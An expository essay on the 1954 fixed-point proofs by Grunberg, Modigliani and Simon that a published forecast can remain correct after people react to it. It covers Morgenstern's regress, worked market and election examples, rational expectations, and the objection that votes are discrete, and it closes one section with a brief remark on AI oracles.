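# Correct public predictions: the 1954 fixed-point results of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, and what they imply for AI oracles

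## How a published forecast can change what it predicts

A correct public prediction is a forecast that comes true even though the people it concerns have heard it and acted on it. From the late 1920s to the 1950s, economists, sociologists and philosophers argued over whether such a forecast was possible, since people can change their plans in response to it. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the social scientist Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, proved that under mild conditions at least one forecast still comes true after everyone has reacted to it.

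If a navigation service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the route fills up. This example comes from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the branch of machine learning that since 2020 has studied predictions that influence their own target. The traffic forecast is self-defeating because announcing it prevents the predicted event. A self-fulfilling forecast brings the event about, as when a rumour that a bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money and the withdrawals ruin the bank.

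### Morgenstern's regress

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, made the classic case for pessimism about economic forecasting in his 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"). According to Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, he made several arguments and sometimes contradicted himself. He argued that economic samples were too small and too mixed for statistical inference, and that the mechanisms behind prices followed only loose laws. Better data and theory might answer both objections, but his other argument, about the public's reaction to a forecast, applies even to a forecaster whose data and theory are perfect.

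The economist Ludwig von Mises later used an example, in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, that makes the steps easy to follow. It is May, business is booming, and a forecaster expects a crash in December. (December is Mises's date; the later dates below simply continue his example.)

1. The forecaster works out, correctly, that the boom would last until December if nobody heard a forecast.
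2. He publishes "December". People sell before December to escape the crash, and their selling ends the boom in, say, September.
3. A more careful forecaster allows for the selling and publishes "September". People now sell before September, and the boom ends in July.
4. Allowing for that as well, he publishes "July", which brings the selling forward again. Each correction provokes a new reaction, and each reaction calls for a new correction.

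Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Professor Moriarty's pursuit of Sherlock Holmes. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on. Morgenstern described this as "an endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*) and thought it would get worse with more than two people. He wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure."

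He concluded that economic forecasting with economic theory and statistics is impossible in principle. Antholz (2006), in *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*, a history of how German economists checked their forecasts, reports that this thesis dominated German economic thinking about forecasting for decades.

### Merton and Popper

Morgenstern had concentrated on forecasts that defeat themselves. The American sociologist Robert Merton examined and named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He wrote that such a prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior", and the new behaviour then makes the false belief true. His main example was a rumour that destroys a sound bank. He contrasted it with predictions about Halley's comet, which cannot alter its orbit. He called forecasts that destroy themselves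 "suicidal" prophecies and discussed them only in a footnote.

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the start, and he thought this was harmful because the prophet can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, puts the same worry in terms of probability. Suppose an economist with worthless theories predicts that a bank will collapse, and publishing the prediction is enough to cause the collapse. The collapse is then certain whether the theories are true or false, so the prediction's being correct is no evidence for them. Kopec also calls a forecast weakly self-fulfilling if publishing it merely raises the probability of the event.

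The philosopher Karl Popper used the broader term "Oedipus effect" for any influence of a prediction on the predicted event, whether it helps cause the event or prevents it. In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother, and the attempts to escape the prophecy bring it about. The term appears in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as journal articles in the 1940s and as a book in 1957. The effect posed a problem for Popper's view that the natural and social sciences share one method, and Oliveira argues in *Popper e o “Efeito Édipo”* that he never removed the resulting inconsistencies.

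Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reads the 1954 papers as a response to the literature that Merton's essay set off. But Simon said he had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek, as Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

### The reaction function and its fixed points

Grunberg and Modigliani began by distinguishing private predictions, which nobody affected by them learns of, from public predictions, which the forecaster announces. Only a public prediction can change the outcome. Everyone in the debate agreed that private predictions could in principle be correct if the forecaster's theory was good enough, or at least that publicity did not prevent it. They disagreed about whether public predictions could be correct.

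Write P for the announced forecast and R(P) for the outcome that follows when P is announced. The rule R, which assigns an outcome to every possible announcement, is the reaction function. A public prediction is correct when the outcome equals the announcement, that is, when

R(P) = P.

Mathematicians call such a P a fixed point of R, because applying R to P gives P. A correct public forecast is therefore possible exactly when R has a fixed point.

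A made-up example shows how this affects Morgenstern's argument. Commuters choose each morning between a tunnel and a bridge, and a radio station announces what percentage of them will take the tunnel. They dislike crowds, so the more tunnel traffic the station predicts, the fewer drivers go there. If the station announces P percent, the percentage who actually take the tunnel is R(P) = 100 − P. When it announces 20, 80 percent of drivers take the tunnel. If it corrects its forecast to 80, only 20 percent do, and correcting again brings it back to 20. The station can keep correcting its forecast this way forever and never be right. But if it announces 50, half the drivers take the tunnel and the forecast is correct.

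The regress is real, but Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow from it. He needed to show that every possible announcement fails. The regress shows only that starting with some forecast and repeatedly correcting it for the last reaction may never produce a correct announcement.

A correct public forecast can exist even if successive corrections never settle down towards some value. They never do in the tunnel example, but the station can still announce the correct forecast of 50 on the first morning if it knows R, without publishing a series of failures first. The philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 theorem to mean that correct public prediction is possible provided the corrections do settle down, so that the forecaster eventually catches up with the public. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this was a tempting mistake.

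The correct public forecast can also differ from the correct private one. Suppose 30 percent of commuters would take the tunnel out of habit if the station announced nothing. Then the correct private forecast is 30 percent and the correct public one is 50 percent. A station that announces 50 percent is right, but the same forecast would have been wrong if the station had kept it private.

### Why the curve has to cross the diagonal

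In the tunnel example, solving an equation gives the fixed point. The 1954 result is much more general because it covers reaction functions whose formula nobody has written down.

The reaction function can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the announced forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1 (a percentage divided by 100, for example). The forecast equals the outcome at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve starts on the left side of the square, where the diagonal is at the bottom, so it starts on or above the diagonal. It ends on the right side, where the diagonal is at the top, so it ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal at least once, and the forecast is correct wherever they meet.

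The proof puts the picture into symbols. It uses the intermediate value theorem from elementary calculus: a continuous function that is positive at one end of an interval and negative at the other equals zero somewhere in between. "Continuous" means, roughly, that the function has no jumps. Let R be continuous, with forecasts and outcomes both between 0 and 1, and define the forecast error

g(P) = R(P) − P.

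At P = 0 the error is g(0) = R(0), which is at least 0 because no outcome lies below 0. At P = 1 it is g(1) = R(1) − 1, which is at most 0 because no outcome lies above 1. If either error is zero, that forecast is correct. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since R is continuous, g is too, so by the intermediate value theorem g(P\*) = 0 for some P\* between 0 and 1. Then R(P\*) = P\*, so P\* is a correct forecast.

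The argument holds however people react, as long as the curve has no jumps and stays between 0 and 1. But how they react affects the number of crossings. Palacio-Vera calls people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do "hermits", and people who do the same as others "trackers". Traffic jams involve hermits, and bank runs involve trackers. A crowd of hermits produces a falling curve, which crosses the rising diagonal exactly once. A crowd of trackers produces a rising curve, which can cross the diagonal several times, so there may be more than one correct forecast of a bank run.

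### Several quantities at once

Forecasters often publish several numbers together, such as inflation, unemployment and growth, and each number can affect all the outcomes. Applying the one-variable argument to each number separately does not prove that they can all be correct at once. For any unemployment forecast, some inflation forecast will come true, but changing the unemployment forecast may make that inflation forecast wrong. The correct inflation forecast may also jump when the unemployment forecast changes only slightly.

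Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer had proved in the early 1910s. It states that every continuous function from a set into itself has at least one fixed point if the set is bounded (it does not run off to infinity), closed (it includes its own edges) and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). For example, if someone crumples one of two identical sheets of paper without tearing it and drops it on the other so that nothing hangs over the edge, at least one point of the crumpled sheet lies directly above the point it covered when the sheets were stacked flat. For forecasts, the set is a box containing every combination in which each number lies between its lowest and highest possible values. The intermediate value argument is the special case in which the box is a line segment.

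Each assumption excludes a way for a correct forecast to be missing. Continuity matters most in practice. Suppose every commuter takes the tunnel if the station announces 50 percent or less, and every commuter avoids it if the station announces more. The outcome is then always 100 or 0, and neither figure is correct when announced: 100 empties the tunnel and 0 fills it. Real commuters have different thresholds, so a slightly higher forecast puts off only a few of them, and the total changes gradually. Holmes and Moriarty are two men choosing between two stations, with no crowd to smooth out the jump, and they are also trying to outwit each other. That makes them a poor model of a public reading a forecast. (People still come in whole numbers, which became an objection to Simon's proof for elections.)

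If the outcome has no limits, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if firms always raise prices by one percentage point more than the announced inflation rate, every announced rate is wrong. There may also be no correct forecast if the forecaster excludes the endpoints of the range. In Mises's boom, suppose each announced end date makes people sell, ending the boom, after half the predicted time has passed. The only correct forecast is then that the boom ends today, the earliest possible date, so a forecaster who refused to consider today would have no correct forecast.

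The outcome must also stay within the range of forecasts the forecaster is willing to publish. A central bank that never announces inflation above 4 percent has no correct forecast if its announcements push inflation to 3 points plus half the announced rate, because the only fixed point is 6 percent. The range must be convex, meaning that it has no gaps. If the radio station refused to announce anything between 40 and 60 percent, it would rule out the only correct forecast.

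These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reaction function that violates them may still have a fixed point. The theorem gives no method for finding one, which Perdomo considers the main limitation of the 1954 papers. Palacio-Vera adds that the forecaster would need to know R, including how much the public believes the forecast, so a correct forecast might exist without anyone learning what it is.

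An AI system that only makes predictions is in the same position as Morgenstern's forecaster once people act on its reports. The oracle in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, for example, reports only the probability of an event. If its report changes that probability, the oracle can be accurate only by reporting a fixed point, a probability that is still correct after people react to it. If there are several fixed points, the one it reports helps determine what happens.

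## Grunberg and Modigliani's proof for a market price

Grunberg and Modigliani worked out their result for the price of a single good. Suppliers in their model decide how much to produce before they know the price, so they go by the price they expect. A published forecast can change that expectation, which changes how much they produce and therefore the price.

The set-up resembles the cobweb model of agricultural economics, as Grunberg and Modigliani noted in a footnote that Velupillai (2007) cites in *Variations on the Theme of Conning in Mathematical Economics*. In the simplest cobweb model, farmers plant according to last year's price. They plant too much after a year of high prices, the large harvest lowers the price, and they plant too little the following year. Grunberg and Modigliani's market also has a forecaster, who announces the coming price.

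### From the forecast to the price

A forecast P affects the price in three steps:

1. Suppliers hear P and form an expected price e. It depends on P, on what they expected beforehand and on how far they believe the forecaster.
2. They produce the quantity S(e) that suits them at that expected price.
3. Buyers bid for what is on sale. The price p settles where the quantity they want, D(p), equals the quantity supplied: D(p) = S(e).

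So P determines e, e determines supply, and supply determines p. Palacio-Vera condenses the whole system of equations into p = R(P), which is possible as long as the equations have a definite solution. ("Reaction function" was Grunberg and Modigliani's own name for R.)

Take an invented market with simple numbers. Buyers want q = 100 − p units at price p. Suppliers produce half as many units as the price they expect, so q = e/2. Before they hear any forecast they expect a price of 80. They give the forecast a weight of 0.6 and their old expectation the remaining 0.4:

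e = 0.6P + 0.4 × 80 = 0.6P + 32.

They therefore supply 0.3P + 16 units. The market clears when 100 − p = 0.3P + 16, which gives

p = R(P) = 84 − 0.3P.

If the forecaster keeps quiet, suppliers expect 80 and bring 40 units, and the price is 60, so the correct private prediction is 60. But if he publishes 60, suppliers lower their expected price to 68 and bring only 34 units, which makes the price 66 and the published forecast wrong.

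To find a forecast that stays correct after he publishes it, he has to solve 84 − 0.3P = P, which gives P = 84/1.3, or about 64.6. When he announces 64.6, suppliers expect about 70.8 and bring about 35.4 units, and buyers pay 64.6.

The forecaster now correctly predicts a price of 64.6, but the suppliers still expect 70.8 because they only partly trust him. A public prediction can be correct even if nobody fully believes it, as long as the forecaster has accounted for that disbelief.

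### What the proof requires

The equation was easy to solve because supply, demand and belief all followed straight lines, but the 1954 proof requires only a bounded range of prices and a continuous R. In the example, the price cannot fall below 0 and nobody buys at 100, so prices range from 0 to 100. Announcing 0 would produce a price of 84, above the forecast, and announcing 100 would produce 54, below it. A continuous R must therefore cross the diagonal somewhere in between.

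The proof requires suppliers' expectations to respond continuously to the forecast, and their production to respond continuously to their expectations. Suppose all the suppliers trust forecasts up to 64 as before, but dismiss anything higher as scaremongering and go back to expecting 80. Any forecast up to 64 then leads to a price of at least 64.8, and any higher forecast leads to a price of 60, so no forecast is correct. As with the commuters, the jump would disappear if suppliers had different thresholds for dismissing a forecast.

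Grunberg and Modigliani claimed only that it was "normally possible" to prove that there was "at least one correct public prediction" (quoted in Velupillai). Grunberg still limited the claim in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), where he wrote that such a prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating forecasts.

The same reasoning extends to several prices at once through Brouwer's theorem. Suppose farmers can grow either wheat or barley. A high barley forecast draws land away from wheat, which makes wheat scarcer and dearer, and a high wheat forecast does the same to barley. If the forecaster announces W for wheat and B for barley, the prices might be

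wheat: 84 − 0.3W + 0.1B

barley: 60 − 0.3B + 0.1W.

The pair W ≈ 68.6 and B ≈ 51.4 solves both equations. If he announces two prices between 0 and 100, the actual prices also fall in that range, so Brouwer's theorem would guarantee a correct pair even if the reactions followed curves that nobody could solve by hand. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that the guarantee can fail in economies with uncertainty.

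### Is private prediction the hard part?

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties in predicting social events "turn out to be those of private predictions" (quoted in Palacio-Vera). Morgenstern had treated publicity as a problem that no amount of knowledge could solve. If the theorem applies, a forecaster who knows the market well enough can allow for his forecast's effect on it, so the remaining difficulty is knowing the market, which private predictions also face.

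How much this establishes depends on what "knowing the market" includes. For the private prediction of 60, the forecaster needs the demand curve, the supply curve and the suppliers' prior expectation of 80. The weight of 0.6 plays no part, because suppliers never hear the forecast. For the public prediction he needs the weight as well, and the answer changes with it:

| Weight suppliers give the forecast | Correct public prediction |
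|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 |
| 0.3 | 62.6 |
| 0.6 | 64.6 |
| 1 | 66.7 |

A forecaster who thinks suppliers believe him completely will announce 66.7. If they give his forecast a weight of only 0.6, the price will be 64. His public prediction will be wrong because he overestimated his credibility, even if his theory of the market and his private prediction are exactly right.

Credibility could be estimated like the slope of the supply curve, but the failed forecast used to estimate it may also change it. In this example, one such forecast is enough. With weight w, announcing 60 leads to a price of 60 + 10w, so a price of 66 means that w was 0.6. The forecaster has now made a public error of 6, so suppliers may trust him less next season, and w may be lower.

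So the conclusion seems right as a claim about what is possible in principle, but it understates what a forecaster needs in practice. Palacio-Vera points out that a competitive market is usually attractive because nobody has to collect all the information about it, whereas Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must collect it all.

Palacio-Vera also describes an extension by the economist Kurt Rothschild, who in 1964 added a public forecaster to a cobweb market that runs for many seasons. If the market is stable and every forecast is correct, the price swings less and less and settles at its equilibrium. The invented market behaves this way if suppliers base their expectations each season on a weighted average of last season's price and the forecast. After the first season's 64.6, the correct forecasts are about 67.0, then 66.6, then 66.7, where they stay. Rothschild found that with imperfect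 forecasts the price never reaches that equilibrium. In the invented market, a forecaster who announced 60 every season would hold the price at about 68.3 instead of 66.7.

Palacio-Vera's own model drops the assumption that the forecaster knows how far people believe him, and lets people revise their expectations after each mistake. The outcome depends on the mix of hermits and trackers. Crop suppliers are more like hermits, because a farmer who expects the others to plant little expects a high price and plants a lot. If there are enough hermits, and people correct only part of each error, behaviour converges on an equilibrium that does not depend on what they first believed. A forecaster who announces that equilibrium turns out right in the end, even if people only half believe him. This is a weaker success than Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind, because their forecaster has to be right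 about the coming price, not just about where prices eventually settle.

Palacio-Vera reverses Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion for trackers, who copy what they expect others to do. Private prediction is generally impossible because the outcome follows expectations, which can shift without warning. But a public forecast comes true if everyone believes it, so the obstacle is the forecaster's credibility. Palacio-Vera gives the example of a forecaster who announces that seven eighths of a group will cooperate, knowing that the real share will be half of whatever he announces. The public forecast is wrong, but his private forecast of seven sixteenths is right. Palacio-Vera concludes that no correct public prediction is possible when people only partly believe the forecaster. That goes too far if the halving applies to every announcement, because a forecast of zero, though perhaps useless,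 would then be correct. Zero is the fixed point that the 1954 theorem guarantees.

Research on performative prediction drops a different assumption, that perfect private prediction is possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a machine learning model may be too simple to predict everyone correctly even if nobody reacts to it. Such a model can be the best one for the behaviour it has produced, even though a different model would have made smaller errors once people had reacted to that model instead. In Grunberg and Modigliani's market a fixed point has no error, so this problem does not arise.

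### Why the corrections need not settle down

Buck's 1963 paper was mostly about how to test theories when forecasts affect what they forecast. *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, a reply by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, explains the main idea, which is that calling a prediction reflexive assumes a difference between the normal conditions for the event and the conditions after someone has interfered with them. In the crop example, the price of 66 does not refute the theory that predicted 60, because that prediction was for a market that had heard no forecast. Buck wanted social scientists to avoid both false refutations of this kind and false confirmations.

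In a market like this one, it is easy to make his mistake of thinking the theorem requires the corrections to converge. Suppose the forecaster starts with 60 and repeatedly replaces his forecast with the price it would produce. He does this on paper, so suppliers start from their prior expectation of 80 each time. He gets 60, 66, 64.2, 64.7, 64.6. Each error is 0.3 times the size of the last and in the opposite direction. It looks as though a correct forecast exists because the corrections converge on it.

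Now change the market so that suppliers produce twice the expected price instead of half of it, and let their prior expectation be 30. Demand and the weight of 0.6 stay the same. Suppliers expect 0.6P + 12 and produce 1.2P + 24 units, so

R(P) = 76 − 1.2P.

The private prediction is 40, since suppliers who expect 30 bring 60 units. Publishing 40 would produce a price of 28. Publishing 28 instead would produce 42.4, publishing 42.4 would produce about 25.1, and publishing 25.1 would produce about 45.9. Each correction multiplies the error by 1.2. The eleventh forecast is about 68.3, at which suppliers bring more than buyers would take even for free, and the price falls to zero. Publishing 0 then produces a price of 76, publishing 76 produces 0, and the forecasts keep alternating between the two.

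Yet a correct forecast exists here too. Solving 76 − 1.2P = P gives P = 76/2.2, or about 34.5. If the forecaster announces 34.5 at the outset, suppliers expect about 32.7 and bring roughly 65.5 units to market, and the price is 34.5.

The two markets differ in the slope of R. Whether corrections approach the correct forecast depends on how steeply the curve crosses the diagonal. In a straight-line market, they approach it if R changes by less than one unit for each unit of P, and move away if R changes by more. In the second market, the slope is twice the weight suppliers give the forecast, so corrections would have converged if that weight had been below 0.5. Suppliers react more to a forecaster they trust more, which makes this way of correcting his forecast less reliable.

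The second market shows why Grunberg and Modigliani told Buck in 1965 that he had misunderstood their theorem. Even in the first market, no forecast in the series is exactly right, because each one only comes closer to 64.6 than the last.

Buck's picture better fits a forecaster who does not know R. He may have to learn from his mistakes, and then it matters a lot whether they shrink. There are other ways to find a correct forecast, including Perdomo's.

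### What economists did with the result

In 1961 the economist John Muth asked why suppliers should go on expecting the wrong price. His paper, *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, starts from nearly the same market, in which the good cannot be stored and suppliers must produce it before they know the price. Muth proposed that firms' expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory, and he called such expectations "rational".

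Muth measures prices as deviations from their equilibrium level. If β is the slope of demand, γ the slope of supply and e the price suppliers expect, the price they will get on average is −(γ/β)e. Their expectation is right on average only if e = −(γ/β)e. With ordinary supply and demand slopes, this means e = 0, so suppliers expect the equilibrium price. In the first invented market, suppliers who expect a price p get 100 − p/2, so their expectation is right when p is about 66.7. This is also the correct public prediction when everyone believes the forecaster completely.

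Muth's solution does not require suppliers to find this price by trial and error. In the second invented market, where supply is twice the expected price, the price would swing more widely each year if farmers planted according to last year's price. Muth's suppliers would expect a price of 33.3, and that would be the actual price. The logic is the same as in the reply to Buck.

He defended the assumption that suppliers are this well informed by arguing that if economic theory predicted prices much better than the firms did, someone who knew the theory could make money by speculating, running a firm or selling forecasts. Those opportunities vanish once the firms' average expectation matches the theory's prediction. He also cited studies in which the average expectation in an industry was more accurate than naive forecasting rules and as accurate as elaborate systems of equations. He did not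 claim that individual firms predict perfectly or that they all expect the same thing.

Muth wrote that a "public prediction" in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect on the economy unless it rested on inside information. His condition on what everybody expects means, in this example, that suppliers already expect 66.7. A forecaster who announces 66.7 then tells them nothing new, and if he announces 50 without new evidence, they have no reason to believe him. The price is 66.7 whatever he announces, so the reaction function is flat and private and public predictions coincide.

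In *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2026) complain that economists came to treat this absence of influence as the only rational result, although the 1954 papers had shown only that public predictions could be accurate despite their influence. The complaint is fair to the extent that Muth's conclusion depends on his hypothesis about expectations. If suppliers do not already know what the theory predicts, announcements again influence the price, and the effect depends on how much weight suppliers give them.

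The idea of rational expectations spread slowly at first. In *Rational Expectations* (Hoover and Young 2013), a panel discussion for the fiftieth anniversary of Muth's paper, Kevin Hoover reports that a search of the journal archive JSTOR found 38 items using the phrase in the 1960s, 509 in the 1970s and 3,150 in the 1980s. By then macroeconomists including Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent had taken up the idea. In Sargent's version, people act on a belief about how the whole economy behaves, and their actions help determine how it actually behaves. A rational expectations equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, meaning a belief that the process reproduces.

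Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. Lucas told the panel that nobody had said anything like this before Muth. Velupillai instead traces the fixed-point approach to the 1954 papers, and adds that Grunberg and Modigliani had already used the term "warranted expectation" for what Muth later called a rational expectation. Lucas's claim looks too strong, especially since Muth cited Grunberg and Modigliani. But Lucas was also praising Muth for the more specific achievement of working out together how prices that vary over time shape people's expectations and how those expectations shape the prices.

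Velupillai means the 1954 origin as a criticism. He thinks it led economists to prove first that an equilibrium exists, and only afterwards to invent separate stories about how people might learn to reach it. Buck's forecaster has a similar problem, because the 1954 theorem shows that a correct public prediction exists but the forecaster still has to find it.

Modigliani was proud of his part in the theory of rational expectations but did not think it described real economies. In *An Interview with Franco Modigliani* (Barnett and Solow, 2000), he says he contributed a concept at the heart of the theory, "the existence of expectations that map into themselves". When the economist Robert Solow called such expectations "self-validating", Modigliani corrected him and said "internally consistent". He explained that a self-validating expectation usually means one that comes true because people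 hold it. In the crop market, the expectation of 66.7 is consistent with its own effects, but the price does not simply follow whatever people expect, since expecting a high price leads to a large harvest and a low price.

He called rational expectations a wonderful theory but said he did not believe it described the world. In particular, he rejected the conclusion that government intervention in the economy is always harmful. His counterexample was wages, which do not adjust promptly when unemployment rises.

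Simon went further in his disagreement, holding that people have limited information and limited ability to calculate, and that economists should build their theories around those limits, an approach known as bounded rationality. He, Modigliani and Muth had been colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and wrote a book with Charles Holt, published in 1960. In 1961 Muth cited Simon as an example of the view that economic models assume too much rationality, and replied that dynamic models "do not assume enough rationality". Fifty years later Lucas was still struck by the passage, and described it to the panel as a shy graduate student taking on the most respected professor in the school.

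The philosopher and historian of economics D. Wade Hands examined the connection in his 1990 article *Grunberg and Modigliani, public predictions and the new classical macroeconomics*. Polakow and colleagues cite his work when noting that both Modigliani and Simon viewed rational expectations negatively. Esther-Mirjam Sent has also written about this history. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite her and Muth when they write that some economists hoped the revolution that began in 1954 would eliminate the problem of influential forecasts.

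Sargent later wrote a book about bounded rationality in which the people in his models behave like econometricians, estimating how the economy works from data. Simon read the manuscript and still objected, according to QuantEcon's *A Peculiar Definition of Bounded Rationality*, a page on an economics teaching site. He wrote to Sargent that he found the pretence preposterous and advised him not to call it bounded rationality. The 1954 proofs don't require people to behave like econometricians. A correct public prediction exists even if suppliers give a forecast a weight of 0.6 out of habit, without any theory of the market.

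## Simon's proof for an election, and the objection that votes come in whole numbers

Herbert Simon's 1954 paper *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* asks whether a pollster can publish a figure that the vote will match, even if some people change their vote after reading it. His proof that this is possible works in the same way as the one for a market price. Critics later argued that the proof fails because votes come in whole numbers, whereas a price can take almost any value.

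Simon's model describes the support for one of two candidates, A, with three numbers:

- I is the share of voters who intend to vote for A before any forecast appears.
- P is the share that the pollster publishes as the forecast.
- V is the share that A receives on polling day.

V depends on I and P. Once voters have formed their intentions, I stays the same whatever the pollster publishes, so V varies only with P. The reaction function gives V for each value of P. A private forecast is correct if it equals I, and a public one if it equals V.

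Simon called it a bandwagon effect when people are more likely to vote for a candidate they expect to win, and an underdog effect when they are less likely to. The reaction curve is flat at height I if voters ignore the forecast, slopes upward if there is a bandwagon effect, and slopes downward if there is an underdog effect.

As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present it, Simon's graphical proof is that an unbroken curve across the square must meet the diagonal. The curve can bend in any way, so the proof also covers voters who abandon a candidate with a small lead but switch to one with a large lead.

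### Why voters might react

Voters have a less obvious reason than crop suppliers to care about a forecast. When Ronald Reagan had a large poll lead in the 1984 US presidential election, his opponent Walter Mondale said, "Polls do not vote, people vote." The economist Alex Cukierman took this to mean that Mondale thought a good poll could win Reagan more votes. Cukierman showed how that could happen even if every voter is rational in *Asymmetric Information and the Electoral Momentum of Public Opinion Polls* (1986).

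In his model, the candidates differ in their political positions, which everyone knows, and in their ability to govern, which only informed voters know. Suppose a poll shows unusually strong support for the right-wing candidate. Informed voters may have noticed that she is capable, or the public may have moved to the right. Uninformed voters can't tell which, so they reasonably attribute the result partly to each, and some of them switch to her. If the public had in fact moved to the right, she wins by more than she would have without the poll.

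### Adjusting a poll before publishing it

A simple formula shows what a pollster would have to publish:

V = I + k(P − 0.5).

The number k measures how strongly voters react to the forecast. If k is 0.3, A gains 0.3 points of the vote for each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50, and loses 0.3 points for each point by which it falls below 50. This is a bandwagon effect, while a negative k gives an underdog effect. Suppose 48 percent of voters intend to vote for A.

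| | Bandwagon, k = 0.3 | Underdog, k = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote if the pollster publishes 48% | 47.4% | 48.6% |
| Correct public forecast | about 47.1% | about 48.5% |

Setting V equal to P and rearranging gives the second row:

P − 0.5 = (I − 0.5) / (1 − k).

A is 2 points short of half before the poll appears. The bandwagon effect increases the shortfall to 2/0.7, or about 2.9 points, and the underdog effect reduces it to 2/1.3, or about 1.5.

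Adding up reactions to reactions gives the same answer. With the bandwagon effect, A loses another 0.6 points when a shortfall of 2 points is published. Including that loss in the forecast makes A lose a further 0.18, then 0.054, and so on. The total, 2 + 0.6 + 0.18 + 0.054 + …, approaches about 2.9. In *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Rochberg (1967) suggested handling such chains with this kind of sum, known as a power series. He thought it might relieve the "vague emotional discomfort" that people feel about an infinite series of reactions. His example was a president who predicts a fall in the stock market. Some investors sell because they believe him, others sell because they expect the believers to sell, and so on.

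A pollster who knows k can therefore correct the poll before publishing it, and the correction doesn't magnify errors in the poll itself. Suppose the interviews put A at 49 percent when A's true support is 48, and the pollster knows that k is 0.3. The adjusted forecast is about 48.6 percent and A receives about 47.6, so the public forecast is off by 1 point, the same as the private one. This supports Grunberg and Modigliani's view that private prediction is the hard part, so long as the pollster knows how voters react.

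Adjusting for the wrong reaction can make the forecast worse. If the pollster expects a bandwagon effect of 0.3 and publishes 47.1, but voters have an underdog effect of the same size, A receives about 48.9 percent. The forecast misses by 1.7 points, whereas the unadjusted 48 would have missed by only 0.6. In a race this close, a pollster who doesn't know the direction of the effect would probably do better to publish the unadjusted figure. Even the right adjustment is less than 1 point, which is smaller than the standard sampling error of about 1.6 points for a random poll of 1,000 people.

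Adjustment matters more in a one-sided race, because in the formula a forecast's effect grows with its distance from 50. If 30 percent of voters intend to vote for A and k is 0.3, publishing a forecast of 30 percent reduces A's vote to 24 percent. The correct forecast is about 21.4 percent.

A poll result describes what people told interviewers, while a forecast is about how they will vote. A pollster who gets 48 percent from the interviews but publishes 47.1 percent as the poll result has misreported the interviews, even if the candidate then gets 47.1 percent of the vote. Publishing both figures would be more honest, but voters could then react to either, so the pollster would need a reaction function for the pair.

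### Can a correct forecast change the winner?

In the example, A loses under either correct forecast. The formula gives this result whenever k is below 1, because dividing A's shortfall by a positive number still leaves a shortfall.

An incorrect forecast can change the winner. With the bandwagon effect, publishing 57 percent for A produces a vote of 50.1 percent. The pollster names the winner correctly but overstates A's share by almost 7 points. The forecast causes A's win, much as the rumour in Merton's essay ruins a sound bank. With the underdog effect, the pollster can get A elected by publishing 43 percent, which also produces a vote of 50.1 percent.

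A correct forecast can change the winner too if voters react differently. If k were 1.5, each extra point in the forecast would bring A more than a point of the vote, and 54 percent would be a correct forecast although only 48 percent had intended to vote for A. (So would 0 and 100, since the vote cannot go outside that range.)

A weaker reaction is enough if voters don't treat 50 percent as neutral. In Cukierman's model, the uninformed learn from a poll by comparing it with what they expected, so a trailing candidate who does better than expected can gain votes. Suppose voters expected 40 percent for A and react to the difference from that figure:

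V = 0.48 + 0.3(P − 0.4).

The correct public forecast is now about 51.4 percent. A wins with that share if the pollster publishes the forecast, but loses with 48 percent if the pollster says nothing. The pollster therefore decides the election by choosing whether to publish, and can't make that choice on grounds of accuracy, because the forecast is correct either way.

### The objection from whole votes

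In *The Role of Mathematics in the Exploration of Reality* (1982), the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon's proof wrongly treats shares of the vote as continuous quantities, which can take every value between 0 and 1. Among 100 voters, A can receive 47 or 48 votes but never 47.14. The graph of R is then a row of separate dots, which can pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it.

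Simon answered Aubert in the same journal issue, in *Election Predictions: Reply*. He returned to the subject fifteen years later in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (Simon 1997), more than forty years after his proof.

The cosmologist John Barrow brought the objection to a wider public in his 1998 book *Impossibility*. In *Taking it to the limits* (1998), a review of the book for Times Higher Education, the economist Steven Durlauf wrote that Barrow had missed the point. Simon had wanted to show that it is logically possible for a published poll to be accurate, and in Durlauf's view this conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption Barrow criticised. Barrow replied in a letter, *In short* (1998), that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices."

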